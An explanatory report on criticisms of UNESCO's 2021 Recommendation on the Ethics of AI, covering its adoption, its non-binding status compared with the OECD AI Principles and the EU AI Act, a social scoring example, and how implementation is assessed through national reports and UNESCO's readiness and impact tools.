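# Criticisms of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

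## What the Recommendation says and how states adopted it

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is an international standard for how governments, companies and other organisations develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021, and UNESCO published it the following year. Its 141 paragraphs, which states apply voluntarily, cover subjects ranging from data protection and legal liability to gender equality and endangered languages. JURIST's *UN countries adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) quotes Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, calling it "the first global normative framework" for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted AI principles in 2019, but for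 far fewer countries.

### UNESCO and its two kinds of instrument

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Governments agreed its founding treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022 edition), in London in November 1945. Under Article I, UNESCO's purpose is to contribute to peace and security by promoting collaboration among nations in those fields, and so to further respect for justice, the rule of law and human rights. The same article forbids it to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. UNESCO can propose common standards, collect reports and give advice, but it cannot inspect an AI developer or order a parliament to pass a law.

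UNESCO's supreme body is the General Conference, which normally meets every two years and gives each member state one vote. It can adopt two kinds of standard, conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty. It needs a two-thirds majority to pass and binds the governments that choose to ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and governments do not sign or ratify it. It sets out principles and norms and invites states to apply them through their own laws and policies. Member states do have some procedural duties, such as reporting on the action they have taken, but they have no treaty obligation to follow the substance of a recommendation.

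Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning international rules that states agree to but have no legal duty to follow. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes UNESCO's recommendations on education as non-binding, but holds that states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement them. Shortly before the AI Recommendation was adopted, Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had followed the drafting closely, wrote in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that it expected the text to have "significant normative value" because states had negotiated it at the global level. It also thought the text might inform the AI laws then in preparation at the European Union and the Council of Europe.

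### From mandate to adoption

Azoulay launched the project in 2018, according to the UNESCO press release in The Living Library's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*. COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, produced a preliminary study in 2019. In November of that year the General Conference instructed the Director-General to prepare a standard on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation", so states had chosen a non-binding instrument before drafting began.

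UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) gives the fullest account of what came next. In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who wrote a first draft in six weeks that spring. UNESCO ran a public consultation on it from June to August. The experts then revised the draft, and in September it went to the member states, which had until 31 December to comment. Comments came from 48 states, about a quarter of the membership, and from two observers. UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working the comments into the text.

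Governments negotiated the draft online in two sessions, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The April session covered only a very small part of the draft. To speed things up, the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had delegates limit themselves to substantive amendments that mattered greatly to their countries, and arranged informal consultations between the sessions. In these consultations, 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours over 12 days going through more than 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. The experts could not make decisions, so the June session approved the paragraphs one by one and reopened a few.

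Much of the argument was about how ethics relates to law. Some governments feared that a text on ethics would treat human rights as outdated and replace them with something looser, and they insisted that human rights law come first. Global Partners Digital had made the same complaint about earlier drafts and welcomed the change. Iran and Russia wanted to delete the reference to the precedence of human rights in paragraph 65, but the other delegations kept it. That paragraph also asks states to consider local customs and religious traditions. Japan thought it unwise to rule out legal personality for AI systems, but paragraph 68 still advises against granting it. Paragraph 39 contemplates sharing code or datasets where AI seriously threatens human rights. Singapore warned that this could infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. Russia also thought that the chapter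 on monitoring put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not regard as UNESCO's job.

In these disputes, the non-binding form often helped the delegations that wanted firmer language. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, partly because a voluntary text could not override national law. Russia got the words "on a voluntary basis" added to the clause that recommends the text to member states. Delegates then cited those words as a reason not to weaken the next clause, on the role of business. A state that disliked the outcome could have its reservation noted in the rapporteur's report without blocking the text.

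The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave the day as Thursday, but Thursday was the 25th, when Azoulay was due to present the text to the press. The figure of 193 was UNESCO's entire membership at the time, and it refers to agreement in the General Conference rather than 193 signatures. According to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), journalists at the launch asked about the future of a non-binding text, and UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" it and that it was a step in the right direction.

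### The United States and UNESCO

The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not among the 193. It decided in 2017 to leave UNESCO, mainly because the organization had admitted Palestine as a member state (JURIST, *US to rejoin UNESCO 5 years after leaving over Palestine membership*, 2023). Under UNESCO's Constitution, a notice of withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so American membership ended at the close of 2018. The United States attended the 2021 negotiations as a non-member observer.

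The United States rejoined in July 2023 as the 194th member, according to CBS News' *U.S. rejoins UNESCO*. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press attributed the return mainly to concern that China had filled the gap in leadership. On 22 July 2025 Washington announced that it would leave again, its third withdrawal according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025). The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, and the country remains a full member until then, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). A Chinese news report of 30 September 2026, 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会*, still listed UNESCO among the bodies that the United States had announced it was leaving.

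The Recommendation is addressed mainly to UNESCO's member states, a group the United States joined in 2023 and will leave at the end of 2026. Its departure also affects the remaining members, because UNESCO's budget helps pay for the staff who advise governments on applying the Recommendation. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) reports that delegates at the Board in October 2025 worried about the strain that withdrawals were putting on the budget, and that many favoured a budget with no nominal growth.

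### From values to policies

The core of the text has four layers, which run from the general to the practical.

| Layer | Paragraphs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Four values | 13–24 | Human rights and dignity; flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | 25–47 | Proportionality and do no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |
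| Eleven policy areas | 48–130 | Ethical impact assessment; governance and stewardship; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 131–134 | Checks by states on their own AI ethics policies, with methods and support from UNESCO |

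Paragraph 10 describes values as "motivating ideals" that inspire good conduct and form the foundation for the principles. The principles state these values more concretely so that governments can build them into policy. Paragraph 48 presents the policy areas as the means of putting both into practice.

The provisions on the environment follow this sequence. Under the value of environmental flourishing, paragraph 18 calls on everyone involved in the life of an AI system to reduce its environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. Under the principle of proportionality, in paragraph 25, nothing done in developing or using an AI system should exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Paragraph 86, in the policy area on the environment, cites this principle and calls on governments to ensure that developers and users favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources.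 It also calls for rules requiring evidence that an application will have its intended effect, and advises against using AI where the environmental damage would be disproportionate. Under paragraph 131, governments should then monitor "credibly and transparently" how such a policy works. Each country decides what counts as disproportionate damage and who makes that judgement.

Paragraph 140 of the Recommendation asks readers to treat its values and principles as complementary and to read the document as a whole. When values or principles conflict, as when a demand for transparency would expose private data, paragraph 11 calls for assessing the particular context, within the bounds of proportionality and human rights. The Recommendation does not rank its ten principles.

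Some of the content reflects the drafting group's worldwide membership. Paragraph 23 includes the idea that every human belongs to a greater whole. When the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph came from, the report by UNESCO's rapporteur gave its source as Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

In paragraph 49, UNESCO also undertakes to develop two practical tools: a Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), for judging how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, and an Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), for examining the likely effects of a particular AI system. Both are for "interested" member states, a word delegates added during the consultations between the two sessions.

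### The limits in paragraphs 1 and 2

Paragraph 1 restricts the Recommendation to ethical issues of AI "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate". Paragraph 3 names the central fields as education, science, culture, and communication and information. The text is still broad, with whole policy areas on labour markets and health care. Much of this breadth probably comes from UNESCO's constitutional task of furthering respect for human rights, which AI can affect in almost any field.

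The limits of UNESCO's mandate did matter on questions of security. A few states, most persistently Iran, asked for language against unilateral coercive measures, which include economic sanctions. Most delegations refused, saying that such questions of international law and security were outside the mandate. None of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas covers military AI. The closest provision, in paragraph 36, is that humans should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

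In paragraph 2, the drafters declined to give a single definition of AI because, they reasoned, it would have to change with the technology. They instead described AI systems as able to process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Delegates disagreed in April over whether AI systems were purely technological or also social. They settled this in June by deleting the word "technical" so that the description would cover the broadest range of systems.

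The paragraph also covers the whole life cycle of an AI system, from research and design through financing, trade and use to disassembly. It defines an "AI actor" as anyone involved in at least one of these stages, from a multinational company to an end-user. A description this broad stays applicable as the technology changes, and it needed no amendment to cover the general-purpose models that companies released after 2021. It is less useful to legislators, who have to decide exactly which systems a rule covers and who must obey it.

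### The criticisms

Critics object that the Recommendation is not binding and that nobody can tell whether states carry it out. They also say its principles are too broad to apply. Global Partners Digital pointed to undefined terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies, which governments could interpret as they liked. Another criticism is that the Recommendation neglects catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control.

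## Voluntary principles compared with the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act

Critics fault the Recommendation for having no binding legal force and for wording its principles too broadly to apply. Either criticism could be right without the other, since a voluntary code can be much more precise than a treaty. Comparing the Recommendation with the OECD AI Principles, which are also voluntary, and the EU AI Act, which is a law with fines, helps to separate the two criticisms.

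### Legal force

In the adopting clauses of the 2021 Recommendation, the General Conference recommends that member states "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions of this Recommendation". UNESCO's older *Recommendation concerning Education for International Understanding, Cooperation and Peace* has a similar clause without the word "voluntary". The older text also asks states to report to the General Conference on what they have done, a request that the 2021 adopting clauses do not include.

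States still have to report, because the duty comes from UNESCO's Constitution, a treaty that every member has accepted. Under Article IV, each state "shall submit" a recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the close of the session that adopted it. The 2021 session was due to close on 24 November, which put the deadline at 24 November 2022. Under Article VIII, each state must also report on the action it has taken, at the times and in the manner the General Conference decides. UNESCO (2024), an evaluation of reporting on the organization's culture conventions and recommendations, likewise states that all members must report on three culture recommendations even though these are not legally binding.

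A government can meet both duties by sending the Recommendation to its parliament, advising against any action and then reporting to UNESCO that it took none. The Constitution sets no penalty for failing to report, although a member whose arrears exceed its contributions for the current and previous years loses its vote in the General Conference unless the Conference excuses it.

Some of the Recommendation's content binds states because it restates human rights law. Under paragraph 57, for example, public authorities should assess their AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations. A state that has ratified the relevant treaties has those obligations whether or not it applies the Recommendation. The objection that the Recommendation is not legally binding therefore applies fully only to what it adds, such as ethical impact assessments and the independent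 AI ethics officers suggested in paragraph 58.

The OECD AI Principles have much the same legal status as UNESCO's Recommendation. The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it issued the AI principles as a recommendation. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), such texts are not legally binding but represent "a political commitment", with an expectation that governments will do their best. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles by 2024. UNESCO's reporting rules are stricter on paper. Its Constitution requires each government to report, while the OECD gives the task to its Digital Policy Committee, which must report to the Council within five years of the latest revision and at least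 every ten years after that.

The EU AI Act is binding law. As reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), it covers those who develop, import, distribute or use AI systems in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Its definitions of "provider" and "deployer" (roughly, developer and user) expressly include public authorities. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those built solely for scientific research.

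Not all of the Act applies yet. Legislators revised its dates through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the resulting schedule:

- The original list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025.
- Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.
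- Transparency rules, such as those on telling people that they are dealing with AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. Enforcement of the rules then in application began on the same day.
- New prohibitions, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026.
- The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027.
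- The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Many of the Act's requirements for governments are therefore still years away.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets the penalties. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, which it is when turnover exceeds €500 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

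| | The Recommendation | OECD AI Principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed | UNESCO's member states, with guidance for companies and others | Endorsing governments (47 jurisdictions in 2024) and everyone active in the life of an AI system | Developers, importers, distributors and users of AI systems, including public authorities |
| What is required | Voluntary application; submission to national authorities within a year; reports to UNESCO | Best efforts to carry out five principles and five policy recommendations | Compliance with bans, transparency rules and duties for general-purpose models; high-risk rules to follow |
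| Who enforces | Nobody | Nobody; a committee reports to the OECD Council | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| What breach costs | No penalty | No penalty | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices; less for other breaches |

### Vague wording

Angshuman Kaushik, a researcher in AI policy, raised the objection about wording within weeks of the adoption. Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO’s Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, cited paragraph 52, under which governments and businesses should take "appropriate measures" to monitor every phase of an AI system's life, and argued that they need guidance on what this means and how it would work. Paragraph 52 does give some guidance by listing what to monitor: the algorithms used for decisions, the data, and the people and organisations involved. Paragraph 53 adds external review and requires that assessors be able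 to audit and trace a system. An official drafting a rule would still have to decide how often to check a system, what error rate is too high, and who does the checking.

Kaushik's other example is the courts. Paragraph 62 calls for oversight bodies, such as data protection authorities, to monitor the AI systems that states acquire for sensitive uses, including in the judiciary. Kaushik asked whether a data protection authority can oversee an independent court, and whether this would overlap with supervision by higher courts. The paragraph covers the software's social and economic impact, not the court's rulings, and paragraph 63 calls for safeguards for judicial independence. A state could give the job to a body run by judges, but the text does not require this, so a government that wanted more influence over its courts could choose a different body.

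Conflicts between principles raise a similar problem, since paragraph 11 leaves them to case-by-case judgment. That judgment is limited when human rights are involved, because any restriction of a right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Courts have long applied tests of this kind, so a judge can use them when the police want to keep an algorithm secret and a defendant needs to see it to get a fair trial. The paragraph gives much less guidance when no right is clearly involved. For example, a health ministry might have to choose between a large model that serves more languages, which is better for inclusiveness, and a smaller one that uses less energy, which is better for sustainability. The Recommendation offers no way to decide between them beyond proportionality and consultation.

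Global Partners Digital gave the final text a mixed review in August 2021. It welcomed the firmer grounding in human rights and the specific language on social scoring and mass surveillance. It found the rule against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI too weak, and wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. Refusing a benefit claim, for example, has legal effects but is not a life-and-death decision. Paragraph 26 also calls for a final human decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, but many ordinary administrative decisions would still fall outside it. The organisation also had mixed feelings about the planned Ethical Impact Assessment, which it thought might become a standard tool for states and companies or might distract them from assessments based purely on human rights.

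The Recommendation's drafters left some precision to later standards. Under paragraph 64, states and international organisations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can determine how far a system complies. The EU AI Act is binding, but it also depends on later standards to make its rules precise enough to apply. Cooley reports that legislators postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the harmonised technical standards, which companies need to show compliance, were not ready.

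Some voluntary texts are less vague than others. In *The Gender Code* (2025), Jelena Cupać, a political scientist at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, searched the main international AI documents for explicit references to gender and for broader norms, such as fairness, that could cover it. The OECD AI Principles mention gender once, in a list of inequalities to reduce. UNESCO's Recommendation has a policy area on it. Under paragraphs 87 to 92, governments should ensure that AI does not widen the wage gap or reproduce stereotypes, and should support women's participation in research, business and every stage of an AI system's life. Cupać concludes that UNESCO's text leaves less room for interpretation.

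Cupać compares only the wording of the texts and does not measure whether women fare better where governments follow the more detailed one. She also finds that AI governance generally lacks robust enforcement, and considers the EU AI Act the most advanced on practical implementation. But the study is evidence against the claim that the Recommendation is uniformly vague, because the Recommendation is much more specific on gender than the OECD's text, which is also not legally binding.

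### Example: a public authority that scores citizens

Suppose a city government uses AI to score its residents based on their online activity, social contacts, purchases and whether they pay bills on time. People with low scores get worse access to public services. The European Commission gives a similar example in its guidelines on prohibited practices, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

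Under paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This clearly advises a city against running a social scoring scheme, with no exceptions. Under paragraph 38, residents should also be able to learn the reasons for decisions that affect their rights and have a member of staff review them. But the Recommendation does not define social scoring, so the city could claim that its scheme is a "civic reliability index" instead. If the city ignores the advice, it faces no penalty under the Recommendation, and residents have no body to complain to. They would have to rely on national law or human rights treaties.

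The OECD AI Principles do not mention social scoring. Principle 1.2 calls for respect for dignity, autonomy, privacy and non-discrimination, and for safeguards such as human oversight. Under principle 1.3, people harmed by a system should get enough information to challenge its output, and principle 1.5 calls for systematic risk management. A city's social scoring scheme seems hard to reconcile with dignity and autonomy, but the city could answer that it had published its method, tested for bias and set up an appeals office, and the principles contain nothing that would settle the dispute.

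Article 5 of the EU AI Act is more exact. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it prohibits supplying or using AI to evaluate or classify people over a period of time on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The city's scheme probably meets both conditions, because it uses people's friendships and shopping to decide their access to public services, and losing those services is a severe penalty for a late bill.

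The Act's ban is narrower than paragraph 26 of the Recommendation. According to FPF, the Commission's guidelines exclude credit scoring and fraud detection that use relevant data for a clear and lawful purpose. A welfare office would usually fall outside the ban if it checked claims against declared income, but not if it estimated the risk of fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. The Act therefore still requires judgment, as paragraph 11 of the Recommendation does. But the Act also gives authorities the power to make that judgment and act on it, and gives residents the right to lodge a complaint with them.

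However, the headline fines may have little effect on the city, because Article 99(8) lets each EU country decide how far its public authorities can be fined. The same scheme could lead to a large fine in one country and none in another. CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure* gives a maximum fine of €1.5 million for prohibited practices by the EU's own institutions. FPF found in March 2026 that no authority had yet announced enforcement action over social scoring.

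Older laws can also prohibit such schemes. The Dutch tax administration kept a register of suspected fraud that combined personal data from several sources. FPF recounts that the Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. The authority relied on data protection law, not the AI Act. The Recommendation's lack of legal force may matter little to residents of a country with strong privacy law and independent courts. It matters most where those protections are weak, and the Recommendation may be one of the few standards the government there has accepted.

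### The case for a voluntary text

The Recommendation's clearest advantage is its reach. At adoption it had the support of 193 states, including China, as Kaushik points out, compared with 47 jurisdictions for the OECD AI Principles. The EU has 27 member states, although its AI Act also affects companies elsewhere. Fewer states might well have joined a UNESCO convention, since some governments that accepted the sentence on social scoring as advice could have refused it as law.

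Kaushik takes the unanimous adoption as a sign of *consensus ad idem*, a legal term for a meeting of minds. That seems generous, because states agree more easily to a text that does not legally bind them. The support of 193 states is stronger evidence that they agree on specific points, such as social scoring, than on undefined values, such as "just" societies.

UNESCO's members also moved quickly on the voluntary Recommendation, going from mandate to adoption in two years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its last main rules will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. The Council of Europe's framework convention, which Cupać identifies as the first binding international treaty on AI, did not open for signature until September 2024. The Recommendation therefore advised EU governments against social scoring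 for more than three years before the Act's ban applied.

The OECD provides the best evidence that voluntary principles can adapt. Its Council revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. In May 2024 the Council amended the principles, for example to call for ways to override or shut down systems that behave undesirably. UNESCO's Recommendation relies instead on broad wording to stay current, and critics call that wording vague. The EU can also change binding law quickly, at least to postpone requirements. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force by July 2026.

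The claim that soft law shapes later legislation is harder to establish for the Recommendation. Its advice against social scoring resembles the ban in the AI Act, but the dates make it an unlikely source. If either text influenced the other on this point, the EU's more likely influenced UNESCO's. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, five days before governments began negotiating UNESCO's text, and by June the EU's data protection bodies were welcoming the planned ban. Global Partners Digital said the new language in the Recommendation brought it into line with EU efforts.

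The OECD has a stronger claim to influence. Its November 2023 definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and lists four kinds of output: decisions, recommendations, predictions and content. The AI Act, a binding law adopted the following June, has an almost identical definition, with the same phrase and the same list. The influence may have run both ways, because the OECD says it edited its definition partly to align with other international processes. In June 2019, one month after the OECD published its principles, the G20 also adopted principles drawn from them.

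The Recommendation has no single definition of AI for legislators to copy. It may matter more to governments that are still working out their first AI policies. Chile, for example, introduced an AI bill after going through UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology.

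## How implementation is measured and what the measurements show

Under paragraph 131 of UNESCO's Recommendation, each government monitors its own AI ethics policies in line with its constitution and conditions. Under paragraph 132, this monitoring should involve a broad range of people, including vulnerable groups. Paragraph 133, the most demanding of the monitoring provisions, calls for continuous assessment of how AI systems affect individuals and society, evaluations of public and private institutions, and tracer studies, which follow people or organisations over time. Paragraph 134 lists optional mechanisms that states "may wish to consider" for this work, such as an ethics commission or an AI observatory.

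The Recommendation assigns no outside body to check the results. UNESCO's role is to supply methods, and paragraph 131 names three: the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), and a method for evaluating AI ethics policies against defined objectives, both before and after they take effect. The evaluation method would come closest to showing whether the Recommendation works, but UNESCO built its implementation programme around the other two, which it launched in Prague in December 2022.

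### National reports

Governments also owe UNESCO reports under its Constitution. Under UNESCO's working document *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, states would generally report every four years. When states adopted the Recommendation, Azoulay repeated that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly on their "progress and practices" (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*).

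Germany sent its first report in February 2025. According to the Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *Erster deutscher Staatenbericht (2025) zur UNESCO-Empfehlung von 2021* (2025), the federal government and the Länder agreed on answers to a UNESCO questionnaire, drawing on contributions from experts. The commission coordinated the process and then published the answers. Publication is useful because it lets anyone check what the governments reported about their own policies.

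UNESCO may not have published a consolidated report on how many states replied in this first round and what they said. If it has, the report is not easy to find. Without such a report, outsiders can read individual reports like Germany's but cannot tell how typical they are.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

Far more is public about the RAM. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out a work plan that its field offices can adapt to each country and to the money available:

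1. UNESCO selects a country, on the advice of its field offices or at the government's request, and secures high-level political support so that ministries will cooperate.
2. It sets up a national team, ideally with members from several ministries, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO itself.
3. A launch event follows, at which UNESCO trains the team and agrees a timetable with it.
4. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support. The team may meet halfway through to discuss missing data.
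5. The team presents a draft report at a closing workshop, where a wider group can comment.
6. UNESCO publishes the final report, with a roadmap of the institutions that the country needs to build or strengthen. The government can ask for a new assessment later.

The questionnaire has more than 150 items, counting sub-questions. It starts with a few general questions, such as whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation and whether it tells people when a public service uses AI to profile them. The rest fall under five dimensions. UNESCO (2025), a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, gives a finding from one country under each dimension.

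| Dimension | Examples of what assessors look for | A reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI strategy, data protection law, rules on buying AI, remedies for harm | Chile: poor coordination between ministries on data quality and governance |
| Social and cultural | Gender gap in internet use, training data in indigenous languages, environmental policy | Senegal: women make up fewer than 30% of science and technology students |
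| Scientific and educational | Research spending, AI ethics publications, university courses | South Africa: 15% of people have basic computer skills, against about 44% worldwide |
| Economic | AI job vacancies, business research spending, plans for displaced workers | Indonesia: research and development receives 0.2% of GDP |
| Technical and infrastructural | Internet access, electricity, data centres, quality of statistics | Kenya: 17% of people in rural areas have internet connectivity, against 44% in urban areas |

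These examples emphasise skills and equipment because UNESCO chose them for a paper on science and innovation, but the questionnaire has the same emphasis. Assessors record AI patents per head and the number of "Kaggle grandmasters", the top-ranked competitors on a data science website. A country could do well on both measures and still use AI to abuse its citizens. The questionnaire has no item on whether public authorities use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, although paragraph 26 of the Recommendation advises against both.

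The legal questions are more detailed. For a data protection law, assessors record whether people can have their data deleted, whether the law covers sensitive information such as health records, and whether it provides for enforcement and compensation. For almost every law and policy in the questionnaire, they also record whether anyone has assessed how well it works. If no one has, the assessors do not have to do so themselves.

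### How many countries, and who pays

UNESCO said in its 2025 submission that the RAM was under way in over 70 countries, more than a third of its membership. Before the 2024 Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* had reported a plan for just over 50.

The figure does not distinguish finished assessments from those that have barely begun. UNESCO promised to publish the country reports on its online observatory, and some are out. Chile's appeared in 2023, and the UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out in November 2025. The OECD's policy database has an entry for the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), according to which Cambodia has worked on data protection and cybersecurity laws but has no final AI strategy. The Hariri Foundation's *AI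 Reports Observatory* also lists Ghana and Ukraine. Including the four other countries whose results UNESCO quoted in 2025 (Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya), at least nine countries have some findings in public. There seems to be no official total.

Donors pay for most of this work. The submission describes three main sources:

- The Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded pilots in four countries, then assessments in five more, and is now paying for another six.
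- Japan funded pilots in six countries, a further 12 assessments and then six more, with a focus on Africa and small island states.
- The European Commission supports a project to pilot both the RAM and the EIA in 18 countries.

If no country appears twice, these programmes cover 57 of the 70 or more countries. The arrangement has let UNESCO work in countries that could not easily have paid for an assessment. It also means that somebody has to find new money to carry out the roadmap once the report is finished. The McGovern Foundation's latest grant does include follow-up work and a synthesis of the completed assessments.

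### The Ethical Impact Assessment

Under paragraph 50 of the Recommendation, an ethical impact assessment (EIA) should identify an AI system's benefits and risks, along with ways to prevent, reduce and monitor harm. For example, a ministry planning to buy software for sorting welfare claims could use the EIA to work out which claimants the software might treat unfairly, and then change the specification or drop the purchase.

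The EIA is much closer than the RAM to the decisions that affect people, but there is less evidence of its use. Under UNESCO's work plan for the RAM, the national team discusses adopting the EIA at the closing workshop, so in many countries it comes up only at the end of a long process. The 18-country European Commission project is a pilot. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue of UN projects, lists the EIA among the tools of a programme for Africa and small island states. Neither source gives the number of AI systems assessed, or an example of a government that changed or rejected a system because of an assessment.

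### Chile and the Netherlands

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM. The consultancy Foresight did the work under contract to UNESCO, in four phases over less than a year, according to indicelatam.cl's *RAM Methodology*. UNESCO's report on the assessment, *Chile* (2023), is 57 pages long.

The findings were mixed. According to UNESCO's summary of the report, Chile's public spending on research and development was only 0.34% of GDP in 2020, and the country ranked fifth in its region for cybersecurity. It did better on online government services, ranking 36th of 193 countries, and on trust in government websites, ranking 40th of 100. The assessors also found no policies on AI and the environment, and little information about how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities.

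In May 2024 the Chilean government issued a revised national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. The RAM may well have helped by giving officials a list of gaps and a reason to talk to each other, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. Chile had published its first national AI policy in October 2021, a month before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, and the 2024 bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU AI Act does. A government interested enough in AI policy to be the first to use the RAM might also have legislated without it.

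Stronger evidence would be a provision in the bill that matched a recommendation in the UNESCO report and had no counterpart in earlier Chilean drafts or in EU law. A comparison with similar countries that had not used the RAM would also help, but governments volunteer for the assessment, so the two groups would differ from the start.

The research organisation TNO did the Dutch assessment. UNESCO's design allows either a domestic research organisation, such as TNO, or a consultancy, which Chile used. The effect of the RAM would be even harder to isolate in the Netherlands. The EU AI Act applies directly there, so the country must meet detailed legal requirements whatever its RAM report recommends. If Dutch agencies start to assess their high-risk systems more carefully in 2027, the Act will be the obvious explanation.

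### Readiness, policy and practice

Much of the dispute over implementation comes from conflating readiness, policy adoption and changes in practice. A country is ready if it has the laws, staff and infrastructure to apply the Recommendation. It has adopted a policy when it passes a rule, such as one requiring public bodies to assess an AI system before buying it. Practice changes when officials do the assessments and stop buying systems that fail them.

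Having a data protection law and a regulator does not guarantee that a government will handle data lawfully. The Dutch tax administration kept an unlawful register of suspected fraud even though the country had a data protection law and a regulator that could enforce it. An assessor using UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) would have had to record both as strengths. Conversely, a country with few data centres and no AI strategy may have a court that stops a harmful system on constitutional grounds.

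The RAM mostly measures readiness and, in its legal questions, the adoption of policies. On public purchasing, for example, assessors record whether a country has rules for buying AI and a special approval process. To learn about practice, they would also need to know how many systems public bodies bought, how many went through the process, and how many the reviewers rejected. UNESCO's members have already endorsed the kind of evidence that some critics ask for, since paragraph 133 of the Recommendation points towards it.

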